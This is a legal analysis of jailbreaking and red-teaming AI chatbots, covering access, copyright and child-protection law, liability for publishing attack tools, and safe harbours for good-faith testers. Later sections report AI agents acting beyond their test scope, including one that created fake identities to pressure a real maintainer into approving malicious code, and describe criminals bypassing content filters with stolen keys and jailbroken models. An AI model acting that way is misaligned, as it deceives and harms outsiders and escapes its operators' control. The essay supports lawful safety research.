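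The same court was more sympathetic to hiQ, a business that collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of employees' skills. LinkedIn sent hiQ a similar letter and blocked its bots. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found at least a serious question whether the CFAA applied to pages that anyone could view. The judges reasoned that "authorization" implies that visitors ordinarily need permission, so banning one visitor from an open place, as a shopping mall might ban a customer, does not make that visitor's access unauthorised under the Act. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so it did not finally decide the point. Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ’s Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* stresses that the ruling covers only public information, and that a site with password authentication could be different.

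Chatbots fall on both sides of that line. An API that requires an account resembles Facebook, while the bookshop's chatbot, which anyone can use without logging in, resembles LinkedIn's public pages. The Justice Department's policy is less favourable to the visitor than *hiQ*, because under it a clear written revocation ends authorisation, with no exception for open sites. But under the same policy, a provider can't expect prosecutors to treat a user as a trespasser just because its terms end authorisation automatically when the user breaks them.

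| What the provider has done | Likely position of someone who carries on |
|---|---|
| A filter blocks the message | Still authorised, unless a court treats the filter as a gate |
| The terms say that any breach ends access automatically | Still authorised, under the Justice Department's policy |
| It closes the account and sends a notice | Probably unauthorised if the notice clearly covers the person and any new account; otherwise unclear |
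| It sends the person a clear letter, and the service needs a login | Unauthorised, following *Power Ventures* |
| It sends the same letter, but anyone can use the service without a login | Unsettled: *hiQ* helps the user, and the Justice Department's policy helps the provider |

A member of the university team who registers again with a personal email address might argue that the provider authorised the access by issuing a new password. That argument is weak after *Power Ventures*, where the defendant had working passwords and was still held liable. Once the provider has clearly revoked access, even asking the chatbot a harmless question could be unauthorised access, so jailbreaking is no longer the main issue.

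### Who accesses the target when an agent does the work

The word "access" is harder to apply to a jailbreak agent, because the agent may send messages while the person who started it isn't watching. The closest ruling concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an AI assistant that can search for products on Amazon and buy them for a customer. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon accused Comet of operating inside customers' accounts without identifying itself. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

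On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user "accessed" Amazon's computers and Perplexity did not. The court reached the same result under California's computer-crime law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no earlier decision had settled this question and notes that the court ruled on the facts presented.

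According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. A jailbreak agent exchanges data similarly when the university team rents an attacker model from provider A. The team's software sends the target's replies to A, and A's model returns the next message. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, A is in roughly Perplexity's position, and the team is the one accessing B and C.

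The ruling helps A but not the team. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as technically sound because users operate the tool. The same reasoning makes it harder for an operator to blame the software. The court also did not address whether a user exceeds authorised access by sending a jailbreak. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the case went back to the district court for further proceedings because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction.

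The court also pointed out that Perplexity's assistant can't operate wholly independently. A jailbreak agent that follows one instruction for 50,000 turns has much more freedom than a shopping assistant looking for one item. But the team would probably still count as the user, because it chose the targets, the accounts and the goal.

### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 suit

Unauthorised access is easiest to establish when someone uses another person's login. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017) discusses the Ninth Circuit's decision to uphold the conviction of a former employee who used another employee's password. A person who uses a stolen credential also plainly lacks authorisation under *Van Buren*'s test.

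In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the defendants had taken API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, used software to get past the content filters, and sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Its claims included violations of both the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

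If the allegations about the keys in the Microsoft suit are true, the defendants had no authorisation to use those accounts for anything, including harmless requests. A court could find against them on that ground without deciding whether the filters were an access barrier, so the suit is not a precedent against jailbreaking. The university team pays for its own keys, so it has not committed the main wrong alleged in the Microsoft case.

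### Circumvention under section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires information, a process or a treatment to be applied with the owner's authority before anyone can access the work. The encryption on a film disc is a typical example.

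A jailbreaker certainly tries to bypass something technological. But what is the copyrighted work behind it? There are several candidates:

- The chatbot's software is protected by copyright, but a paying customer already has permission to run it, and a jailbreak doesn't give them a copy.
- The system prompt may be protected if it is long and original enough. A filter designed to keep it secret is the most plausible access control of the four.
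- A novel or song in the training data belongs to its author or publisher. The chatbot company's filter may prevent the model from reproducing it, but the copyright owner hasn't necessarily authorised that filter.
- The harmful answer itself is a poor candidate, since US copyright law protects human authorship and nobody wrote it.

A section 1201 claim over the usual jailbreak for explosives or malware is therefore weak. The claim is stronger if someone tries to extract a secret system prompt or three chapters of a thriller, but a court would still have to accept that a refusal controls access to a work and not merely what the chatbot says. Criminal liability also requires acting wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an academic team would mainly face a civil claim.

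Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The existing exemption for good-faith security research covers lawfully acquired devices and systems whose owner has authorised the work. A hosted chatbot is not a device the team has acquired, and its owner has not authorised the work. The U.S. Department of Justice took its own definition of good-faith research from the Register's 2021 recommendation, but left out the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

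Researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other trustworthiness problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the Register recommended against it, and the Librarian followed her advice. The Register accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing an account. The Register suggested that Congress and other agencies were better placed to act.

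This reasoning was sensible and implies that section 1201 isn't the main obstacle to researchers' work, but it doesn't assure them that a company won't try to use the section against them. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next set is due. Supporters of a new exemption will need to propose it well before then, because the deadline for proposals in the previous round was August 2023, more than a year before the decision. They would also need better evidence that fear of section 1201, rather than fear of a ban, has stopped particular studies.

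### British and European law

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access "of the kind in question" nor has consent to it from someone who does.

This offence is wider than the American one in two ways. A failed attempt can be enough, because the Act requires only that someone with the necessary intent cause a computer to perform some function. In principle, the sender could have committed the offence even if the chatbot had refused all 25,000 messages. Consent also relates to a kind of access, so a prosecutor could argue that a provider consented to ordinary questions but not to jailbreaks. The defence would answer that both are messages to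 a chatbot, so the access is the same and only the content differs. It could add that a newly written answer is not data "held in" the computer. No English court appears to have decided between these arguments.

The 1990 Act has no defence for good-faith research. Security companies have campaigned for one for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Whether it would protect jailbreak testers depends on the wording, because a defence limited to "vulnerabilities" in computer systems might not cover someone who shows that a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

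EU member states define the offence in their own law, but Article 3 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires them to criminalise at least intentional access to an information system "without right" where the person infringes a security measure and the case isn't minor. According to the directive's introductory text, a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings, which resembles the result in *Van Buren*. In both the EU and the United States, the harder question is whether a safeguard that blocks text counts as a computer security measure.

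Germany's national version is section 202a of its Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who, without authority, obtains access to data by overcoming its protection, if the data was not intended for them and was specially protected against unauthorised access. The maximum sentence is three years. A jailbreak fits the word "overcoming" quite well. A stored customer record also fits the description of specially protected data well, but a newly generated answer fits it badly, so the argument again depends largely on what the jailbreak extracts.

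### The university team's position

The university team uses its own paid accounts, sends its messages through the ordinary API and mostly asks for text that the chatbots would have to compose. A CFAA conviction therefore looks unlikely, because the prosecutor would need a court to accept all three premises, and Justice Department policy would discourage bringing the case. A section 1201 claim looks even weaker. These predictions are based on cases about a police database, public profiles and a shopping assistant, and a judge who took the broader view of "obtaining" could decide differently.

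The team could worsen its position without changing its software by adding "reveal another customer's conversation" to its list of goals, because it would then be deliberately seeking data from someone else's account. The CFAA covers only intentional access, so if the agent came across such data while asking about something else, the team could say that it never intended to obtain it. That explanation would be less convincing if the team noticed the leak and let the agent continue.

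A team in Manchester that tries to jailbreak a model on servers in California could fall under both countries' laws, since the UK offence can apply when the accused is in the UK even if the computer is not. A US decision not to prosecute would not bind British prosecutors, who have no equivalent of *Van Buren* to consider and could base a case on a failed attempt.

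## Liability for outputs, tools and agents that leave their target

Written permission from all three providers would settle any dispute over the university team's access, but the team could still break the law by storing a model output that is illegal to possess or by publishing its software. It could also owe damages to a third party if its agent causes harm outside the test.

### Images that are illegal to make

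Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest example of an illegal answer. In England and Wales it is a crime to make, distribute or possess an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", which includes realistic AI-generated images. A separate offence covers unrealistic images such as cartoons (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*).

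A good motive is usually no defence, because the prosecution has to prove only what the person did and knew. In English law, a person makes an indecent image of a child by deliberately doing something that produces it, knowing that the result is, or is likely to be, such an image. A tester who asks an image-generating chatbot for one to see whether it refuses could be making one in this sense if the chatbot complies. The Protection of Children Act 1978 lets a defendant plead a "legitimate reason" for distributing or showing an image, but not for making one. The High Court confirmed this in *Atkins v DPP* (2000), where a university lecturer said he had been doing research.

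The 1978 Act has an exception for images that someone needs to make to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could try to rely on it but would have to prove that making the image was necessary, which would be hard for an outsider nobody had asked to investigate.

US federal law covers somewhat less. Mai and colleagues explain that a 2002 Supreme Court ruling protects images made entirely by computer as free speech, unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. This protection is of limited use to testers, because obscenity depends partly on community standards and can't be determined from the image alone. Federal law also provides a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but an agent running overnight could save a third image before anyone checked the log.

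The rule is strict for good reason. A collector could easily claim to be a researcher, and an image of a real child harms that child regardless of why it was made. But the rule also makes it harder to test whether a product will generate such images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals do not. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from federal law.

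These offences concern images, so a team that tests only text answers mostly avoids them. But many chatbots now also produce images, and an agent that writes its own prompts could request one.

### The UK's scheme for authorised testers

In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create defences for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The technology need not have been built for abuse, so the defences could cover jailbreak tests of an ordinary commercial chatbot. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. It can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

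The university team can't use the scheme yet. The power to create these defences took effect on 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues wrote in November that the defence was still not operational. They found no comparable exemption in the United States.

The scheme will also leave gaps. The Act lists the offences it can cover, including publishing obscene articles, which can be text, and creating intimate images of adults without their consent. The list excludes offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the Terrorism Act 2000. An authorised tester who asked for both abusive images and bomb instructions would therefore have a defence for only part of the test.

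### Personal data and dangerous instructions

Personal data is a more ordinary problem. A chatbot might reveal another customer's address or make up an accusation against a real person, and the team's software would save either automatically. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, storing information about an identifiable person counts as processing it. Whoever decides why and how to process the data must have a lawful basis, keep no more than necessary and store it securely. These rules give research some flexibility, but no general exemption.

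Intent matters more for personal data than for CSAM. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data, or to keep it afterwards, without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. A team that accidentally obtains a customer's address probably hasn't committed an offence by obtaining it, but has a weaker argument about keeping it if it notices the address and leaves it in a shared folder for a year. The Act also has a defence for conduct justified in the public interest, which might cover a short excerpt kept to prove a leak.

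Dangerous technical information falls somewhere between the two. Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offence by recording or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, even with no terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and under the Act this can include academic research, so the university team is in a fairly good position. A hobbyist who collected explosives recipes out of curiosity would have to persuade a court that curiosity was a reasonable excuse.

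The main US federal offence on explosives instructions depends much more on purpose. It covers teaching or distributing such information only if the person intends it to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. An American team that stores the same answers in order to report a jailbreak has neither that intention nor that knowledge.

### Publishing the attack software

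The team may also want to publish its agent so that other researchers can check the results. Several laws restrict making or sharing tools for crime, but they differ in how they define a forbidden tool.

| Law | What it forbids | What usually decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making or supplying an article for use in a computer-misuse offence | Intention, or for suppliers, a belief that such use is likely |
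| Germany, Criminal Code, section 202c | Producing or distributing a program whose purpose is certain data offences | The program's purpose, and intent to prepare an offence |
| US, section 1201, trafficking rules | Offering technology or a service that circumvents access controls on copyrighted works | Main design purpose, lack of other significant commercial uses, or marketing |
| UK, Sexual Offences Act, section 46A | Making, possessing or supplying a thing for creating child sexual abuse images | What the thing was made or adapted for |

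The first two laws depend on another offence. If jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account is not unauthorised access, software that does only this is not a tool for committing that crime. Whether it is unauthorised access remains unsettled, so a researcher who publishes a jailbreak agent cannot be sure whether these two laws apply.

Of the three computer laws, Section 3A is the broadest for publishers. Its term "article" includes programs and data, so a file of attack prompts could qualify. Publishers can commit the offence if they believe the software is likely to be misused, even if they don't want it to be. The maximum sentence is two years. But it is unclear how to apply "likely" to a public download. If 1,000 people download a program and each has a 1% chance of using it for a crime, any one copy will probably never be misused, but at least one misuse is almost certain. Guidance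 from the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has legitimate uses and a legitimate market. A research framework that security firms also use would have a good case on both points.

Germany's section 202c is narrower than many researchers feared. A university teacher and the head of a security company were among those who challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaints in 2009 because the offence didn't apply to their work. The court held that the developer must have made or altered a program for crime, not just made one suitable for it, and that this purpose must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or advertising. A framework that comes with test documentation and reports its results to the provider should be fairly safe, though its name and sales pitch could still suggest a criminal purpose.

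The US rules against trafficking in circumvention tools are mainly a risk for software built to extract secret system prompts or whole novels, because most jailbreaks probably don't circumvent an access control on a copyrighted work. A company can bring a civil claim without proving that the tool's publisher meant harm, and the Librarian of Congress's exemptions don't cover trafficking.

The last offence in the table concerns what a framework contains. A general jailbreak agent is not made for creating abuse images, but adding a set of goals that asks for them, or retraining the attacker model on such requests, gives a prosecutor much stronger evidence of that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. The official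 text of the Act still marks the offence as not in force.

Researchers who publish a trained attacker model can't control how other people change it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which concerns models that generate CSAM, warns that researchers may face criminal liability for later misuse of a model they released. It also advises care with permanent archives, where nobody can withdraw or correct a model after its misuse comes to light.

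### The free-speech objection

US courts treat publishing software as speech, but the government can still restrict it in some cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program for decrypting films. A federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because code also makes a computer do something and the government may regulate that function. In 2024 another appeals court rejected a broad free-speech challenge to section 1201 by a security researcher and an inventor.

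Jailbreak prompts fit that distinction badly. The film program was code that few people would read for its ideas. A jailbreak prompt is ordinary language that a person can read and discuss, but it also makes a chatbot act when someone pastes it in. The government could restrict a great deal of plain English if every sentence that affects a machine counted as a device it could regulate. But if readable text were always immune, a seller could avoid the law by writing his tool in sentences.

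The objection is strongest for a paper that reports success rates and describes a weakness in general terms. It is weaker for a ready-to-run agent that the publisher keeps updating to defeat each new patch, since the updates mostly add functionality. A practical compromise would therefore be for the team to publish its measurements and arguments to everyone and give the working software to fewer people. Scientists in Europe could make a similar argument from academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's constitution both protect, though neither makes every release lawful.

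### What criminals sold in 2026

Two services reported in 2026 are much easier cases. A Russian-speaking seller who calls himself Trim offered "AI Pentest Checker", a tool built on jailbroken Claude models that scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners for making money from the tool, according to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026). Trim said he bought his Claude API key from a reseller for $4.

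The other service, Kriminal, is a subscription chatbot that advertises itself to cybercriminals. Its five tiers run from free to $99 a month, and the more expensive ones include help writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Customers can also buy dossiers on people for 55 to 90 cents each. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security firm ThreatDown traced the service to xAI's Grok through its code and the chatbot's own answers. The evidence that it also uses Claude comes only from the code. Kriminal denies being a jailbroken version of another company's product, and its claim of more than 2,300 active users is unverified.

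A prosecutor could bring a case over services like these without deciding whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access. If a customer uses Trim's scanner to break into a shop's website, the shop is the victim of an ordinary computer crime, and Trim's liability under section 3A depends on what it intended or believed about that break-in. Marketing is strong evidence of both. A university that publishes an agent doesn't normally choose criminals as its audience, supply the account or earn more when people misuse the agent.

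Charging money is a poor test by itself, though. Security firms sell legitimate attack tools, and Trim first posted a free tutorial on a Russian-language forum, then returned with a product less than three months later. A court would learn more from the intended audience, the promised use and what the publisher did after learning of misuse.

### An agent that acts outside its target

In summer 2026, AISI tested agents built on seven models in a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

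In the most serious case, the Mythos agent created fake identities and pressed a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI was testing hacking skills, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak agent that can only exchange messages with one chatbot is much less able to reach other systems. The risk grows if the operator gives the agent a browser or if the target has tools. If the bookshop's chatbot can issue refunds and email customers, an agent that persuades it to insult "a customer" might cause it to email the insult to a real one.

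Criminal law fits such accidents poorly. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish ask in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) whether a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The Act requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when a program causes the intrusion, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). The ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant helps little because that assistant was doing what its users had asked. In the UK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Computer Misuse Act may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system.

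### Operator, contractor or model provider

A civil claim for *negligence* doesn't require intent. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault. He explains in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that claimants would therefore have to find carelessness in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

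AISI ran the test itself, so it would have had to justify its precautions if the malicious code had gone through and damaged people's computers. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters, misconfigured some of its prompts, and had no purpose-built system to monitor the test live. An analysis on Mondaq makes a similar argument about OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, where the company had disabled safety classifiers in an environment that failed to contain the agents.

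AISI could point out that measuring what a model can do at its most dangerous requires removing the filters, that its general monitoring caught the unusual traffic, and that it disclosed what had happened. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deceptive AI, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The maintainer would also have little to claim for, since courts in England and many US states rarely award negligence damages for wasted time alone.

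The model providers are harder to blame for this incident. OpenAI said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, which is a reasonable defence because someone else had turned off its filters. That defence would be weaker if a provider knew its model often exceeded instructions and didn't warn the operator.

Unlike AISI's test, the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July involved a contractor. Claude reached the internet through a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, while Anthropic was both the operator and the model provider. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were affected. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* in Mexico Business News. This is a sensible attitude to repairs,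 but it doesn't settle who would pay. An injured company could sue each firm for its own carelessness. A contract between the two firms could divide the bill but couldn't stop the injured company from suing either of them.

In most tests, the operator should expect to be held responsible first, because it chooses the goal, tools and limits. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar view of agents in general. They are "tasked by humans", he told Scientific American, "and so people have to take responsibility for that."

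Much of such a case would probably depend on the agent's instructions and logs. A vague or faulty instruction suggests carelessness. A clear instruction to contact only one chatbot shows that the operator thought about the danger, but it is not enough if the operator has reason to expect the agent to ignore it. In some of AISI's runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. If another operator repeated the test with the same mix of models and the same rate of out-of-scope runs, about 8%, the chance of at least one in 50 independent runs would be about 99%, so that operator could hardly call the result unforeseeable.

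Logs may help the operator by proving that the agent acted alone, but they may also hurt the operator's case by proving that the agent first left its target on Monday and that nobody stopped it until Thursday. Keeping no logs would be worse, because the operator could neither notice the problem nor show that it had taken care.

### What operators can do

An ethics review should come first, while it is still easy to remove a goal. A test of software can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer in AISI's incident, but it may appear to need no review because many university committees look mainly at research on human participants. The team should tell the committee which people its agent could reach by mistake, and should leave out requests for CSAM unless it has legal authority to make them. Approval is some evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't legalise an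 offence.

Tech Coalition, a child-safety group of technology companies, likewise advises red teams to imitate real misuse only within legal limits. In practice, researchers replace illegal material with legal substitutes, or *proxies*. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on proxies may not carry over to the real threat, so the team should report what it tested and not claim more.

The safest way to handle dangerous answers is not to keep them. Once the judge has scored a reply, the software can delete the text and save only the score, the date and the model version, but then nobody can later check whether the judge was right. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt a small sample for human checking, let two or three named people read it, and delete it on a fixed date. If an illegal image turns up, the team should stop the run, keep everyone else away from the file, avoid copying it into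 a bug report, and get legal advice immediately.

The operator should set scope limits in the network as well as in the prompt. If the agent's computer can connect only to the addresses of A, B and C, the agent can't reach a stranger's server even if it misunderstands an instruction. When the target has tools, the operator should replace them with harmless copies, such as an email system that delivers only to the team.

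Spending caps limit how long a fault can continue. At five cents a turn, the team's 50,000 turns would cost $2,500 in target fees. With a daily cap of $250, a loop that malfunctioned on the first night could spend only a tenth of that budget before someone had to check it. But a single five-cent message can do serious harm, so a cap can't replace live monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," Martin said. The software should also raise an alarm at the first attempt to contact an unapproved address, and a person on duty should be able to stop every session at once.

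The team can lower the risk of publication by releasing its work in stages, first reporting a working jailbreak privately, then publishing the success rates, and giving the software only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. UK AISI and FAR.AI both held back parts of their work in this way. Delay is most useful when somebody can fix the problem in the meantime. Mai and colleagues point out that private warnings fail with services that profit from abuse, because they only help those services hide. Warnings work better with a chatbot company that wants to repair its product, provided the company has a channel for reports and doesn't ban the sender for reporting.

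## Permission and safe harbours for good-faith testing

A team that finds a jailbreak can safely report it to the provider only if the provider won't punish the team for the testing. Testers can get that assurance in several ways, which protect them against different risks.

*Good-faith research* is testing meant to make a system safer, done in a way that avoids harm. The US Justice Department's definition, described earlier, covers only security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) widens it to cover attempts to elicit any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also goes beyond security flaws to include testing for an "unintended outcome". The wider wording helps jailbreak testers because the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according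 to Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

The definition depends on what people do, not on their credentials, so a hobbyist who promptly reports a jailbreak can meet it. Withholding a jailbreak until the company pays would probably disqualify even a professor. HackerOne's other examples of doubtful conduct include taking sensitive data unnecessarily and copying a system to build a competing product.

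### What each protection covers

Written permission is an agreement between one provider and one team. A bounty programme permits testing only for particular flaws, under set rules. A provider's standing promise covers anyone who follows its conditions, without requiring an application. A statutory defence is a rule in legislation that prevents a conviction.

| Protection | Against a ban | Against a suit by the provider | Against prosecution | Against claims by other people |
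|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written permission | Yes, for the accounts it names | Yes, within its terms | Mostly, for access offences only | No, unless the provider agrees to pay |
| Bounty programme | Yes, within its scope | Yes, within its scope | Mostly, for access offences only | No |
| Standing promise | Depends on the wording | Yes, if the research qualifies | Partly, for access offences only | No, but the provider may vouch for the tester |
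| Statutory defence | No | Usually not | Yes, for the offences it lists | Usually not |

A company can give up its own right to sue but can't bind a prosecutor, so Longpre and colleagues describe company promises as protection from civil liability only. This slightly understates the value of the promises, because they can also help testers accused of access offences. Those offences depend on access being unauthorised, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if the provider had publicly called the research authorised. But no provider can authorise someone to make an illegal image, so testers need a change in the law for that, such as the UK scheme that is not yet in operation.

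Claims by outsiders are the hardest to prevent, because outsiders, such as someone falsely accused in a published transcript, haven't agreed to waive them. A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbour statement agrees to make it known, on request, that the researcher acted in good faith. That could be useful evidence, but it wouldn't cover any damages the researcher owed.

### Longpre's two safe harbours

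The 23 researchers who made the 2024 proposal wrote partly from experience. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, suspended the most accounts. After an artist found that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

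Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how common these bans were. They also say OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Even so, their report is more direct evidence of the risk than UK AISI's opinion that companies would probably ban an ordinary account.

The effect on research is harder to measure. Longpre et al. spoke informally with colleagues who described choosing milder subjects, or sharing findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Longpre et al. acknowledge that this sample leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. The sample may therefore understate the problem.

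"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research, even if the research breaks its usage policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend accounts for that research, because a company that had only promised not to sue could still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

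A safe harbour would cover researchers only if they obeyed the law, protected users' privacy and followed a vulnerability disclosure policy. Such a policy sets out when to report a flaw to the company, how long to wait before publishing, and what extra care the most dangerous methods need.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends heavily on who judges whether they complied with it. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith, which would let either company withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues want a standard that researchers could rely on in court.

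The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because the company has to distinguish a tester from a criminal while both are still sending messages. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities and non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social-media data. A company that won't let outsiders approve researchers could instead let researchers register their projects in advance. It could also explain any suspension and offer an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

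Delegation would achieve little if companies chose only a few friendly institutions. Longpre and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data, help choose the institutions.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* also recommends that policymakers make a safe harbour a top priority.

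Longpre and colleagues' paper had one early success when OpenAI, after reading a draft, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although they found the scope ambiguous. Under its bounty rules as of July 2024, OpenAI promised protection for policy-compliant research on "model issues", even though most of that research couldn't earn a reward.

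### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Its customers can adopt it alongside an older one for ordinary security research. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system, a description that fits jailbreaks well.

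HackerOne also addresses the complaint about sole discretion. Under its guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research standards.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while its programme is active. If the bookshop adopted the statement, customers could try to extract the ending of a novel without fear that the bookshop would sue them, but the promise wouldn't bind the company that supplies the underlying model. The statement also contains no specific commitment about account suspensions, so software that bans accounts automatically might still lock out a tester until someone corrected the mistake.

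HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's launch announcement (2026) named no company that had adopted the AI version. HackerOne customers don't have to use the standard wording. Anthropic, for example, is a customer, but its policy posted on the platform in May 2026 made its safe harbour depend on its own "sole determination" of good faith.

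### What the developers' own programmes allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward and turned a temporary programme into an ongoing private one. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free access, for authorised testing only, to a test version of the company's latest model with its live classifiers. Both companies require testers to sign a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

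Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a more open Anthropic channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It requires no NDA, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | The NDA restricts it |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
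| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

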